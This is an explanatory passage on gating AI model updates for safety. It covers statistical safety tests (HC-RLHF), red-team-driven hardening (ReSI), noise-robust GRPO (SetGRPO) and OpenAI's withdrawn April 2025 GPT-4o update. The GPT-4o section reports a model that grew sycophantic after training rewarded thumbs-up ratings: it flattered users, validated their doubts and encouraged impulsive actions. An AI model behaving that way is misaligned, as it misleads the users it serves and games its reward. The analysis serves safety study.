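Here $\tau$ is the cost limit and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. For an error probability $\delta$ of 10% and a large test, $t$ is about 1.28. Suppose the average cost is −0.1, the standard deviation is 2 and the limit is 0. With 1,000 responses, the left-hand side is −0.02 and the candidate passes. With 400, it is 0.03, so the program returns "No Solution Found" and the developer can keep the old model. Training applies a similar but larger safety margin to make a pass more likely.

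The method guarantees a probability of at most $\delta$ of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit. This relies on the t-test's usual bell-curve assumption, which is reasonable for a large test, and on users' prompts resembling the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that new ways of phrasing harmful requests could weaken the guarantee.

As with the drone, a limit on average cost can hide rare but serious harm. A developer could instead limit the share of harmful responses, but checking that a model meets a very low limit requires a huge test. By the same arithmetic as for crash-free flights, showing that fewer than one conversation in 100,000 is harmful takes about 300,000 test conversations with no failures. At a rate of one in 100,000, a service with 500 million conversations a week would still have 5,000 harmful ones a week.

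The choice of cost limit is another weakness. The cost model learns only from differences between two responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every cost would fit the human judgements equally well but could turn a pass into a failure. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, used extra training terms to push harmful responses towards positive costs and harmless ones towards negative costs. Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out, so a cost of zero has no fixed meaning in their method.

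In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and $\delta$ at 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. If the trials were independent, this result would be just enough to rule out a failure rate above 10% with 95% confidence, but the researchers resampled the same data for each trial. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test blocks unsafe ones. In a separate comparison with one trial at each of five cost limits, HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF met the three loosest.

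### Pilot runs and validation panels

In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) screen updates meant to make a model more resistant to harmful requests. In each round, automated attackers try to trick the current model into giving harmful answers, and the successful attacks become training data. The program then tests combinations of attack source and training method in short pilot runs. By default, a pilot uses 512 attacks from its source and either 128 supervised updates or 8 rounds of GRPO. The two best combinations go on to full training.

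A fully trained candidate can replace the current model only if attacks succeed less often against it than against the current model, normally on a panel of 128 held-out requests. It must also score no more than 3 percentage points below the original model on each of two 50-prompt panels, one testing whether it answers harmless questions and the other whether it follows instructions. If no candidate passes, the program keeps the current model. Scores are compared with the original model so that small losses don't add up. If they were compared with the current model instead, a loss of 3 points per round could reach 9 points after three rounds.

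The gate rejected one candidate based on Qwen3.6-27B because supervised training had reduced its instruction-following score from 98% to 92%. The program then used the rejected model as the starting point for GRPO. After 20 steps, the score was 96%, which was close enough to pass, and the success rate of one type of attack had fallen from 26% to 4%.

ReSI has no statistical guarantee, and its panels are small. If the original model answers 49 of 50 harmless questions, a candidate needs to answer at least 48 to pass. A candidate that would answer only 90% of all such questions has an 11% chance of passing. Testing several candidates on the same panel raises the chance that a bad one passes.

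The results are still promising. Across four models, the average success rate of X-Teaming, an attack that adapts over several turns of conversation, fell from 86.0% to 31.5%. ReSI hadn't used X-Teaming in training or selection, so this drop is better evidence than the scores on benchmarks that overlap with the validation panels. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and that their single runs can't establish statistical significance.

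Some harm may have gone uncounted because the judge, another language model, rated each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. A response rated 4 could contain explicitly prohibited content if it didn't fully do what the attacker wanted. The gate also didn't test scientific reasoning or general knowledge, and one model, Ministral, lost about 5 points on a science benchmark and 3 on a knowledge benchmark.

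### Updates that depend on a noisy grader

A language model that grades responses may give the same response different scores on different occasions. In GRPO, one changed score can change the advantage of every response in the group. Suppose four responses score 6, 6, 6 and 8. Their advantages are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. If the grader scores them again and changes only the last score, to 4, the advantages become 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73, which reverses the direction of the update.

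Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SetGRPO*, discard updates that are likely to reverse in this way. Before training, they have the grader score many groups of responses twice and measure how much the advantages change. From this they calculate a set, $C$, that should contain the advantages from a second scoring 95% of the time. If $g_i$ is the gradient for response $i$, a list of advantages $a$ produces the update $u(a) = \sum_i a_i g_i$. The program requires that

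$$\min_{a' \in C}\ \langle u(a),\, u(a') \rangle \ge \tau$$

where $\tau$ is now a threshold of zero or more. A positive inner product means that the two updates point less than 90 degrees apart. If the original update fails, the program tries more cautious versions of it, and it drops the group if none of them passes.

The researchers choose $\tau$ using separate groups that the grader has also scored twice, so that an upper confidence bound on the share of reversed updates stays within a target of 8%. With a four-billion-parameter model, 4.7% of the accepted updates reversed, and the upper bound was 7.8%. About 70% of groups produced an update. The model averaged 60.3 on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.4 for ordinary GRPO. Dropping the same share of groups at random gave 54.8, so the improvement depends on which groups are dropped. The checks added about 25% to the computing time.

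The guarantee covers only the risk that a second scoring would reverse an accepted update. A grader that reliably prefers flattery would give consistent scores, so SetGRPO would accept updates that make the model more flattering. The researchers state that the guarantee doesn't extend to the factuality or harmlessness of responses. The guarantee also assumes that the groups used for calibration resemble those in training. In checks at four points during training, the reversal rate stayed low.

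### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

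OpenAI trains such updates with supervised learning followed by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

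The update generally looked good in offline evaluations, which cover areas such as maths, coding and personality. The small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy.

Some expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI followed the favourable test results over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

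The A/B tests were a weak check on this fault. A test can catch an error in the reward only if it measures something other than that reward, and these tests' measures included thumbs-up ratings, which the training had just begun to reward. If users tend to rate agreeable answers highly, the training makes the model more agreeable, and the change then appears as an improvement in the test.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The new prompt worked rather like a backup controller, limiting the damage until engineers could reload the old parameters.

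OpenAI then changed its release process. It said that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could now block a release, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgement. It began adding tests for sycophancy, said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let volunteers try some updates before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations, since it had thought this one too minor to announce.
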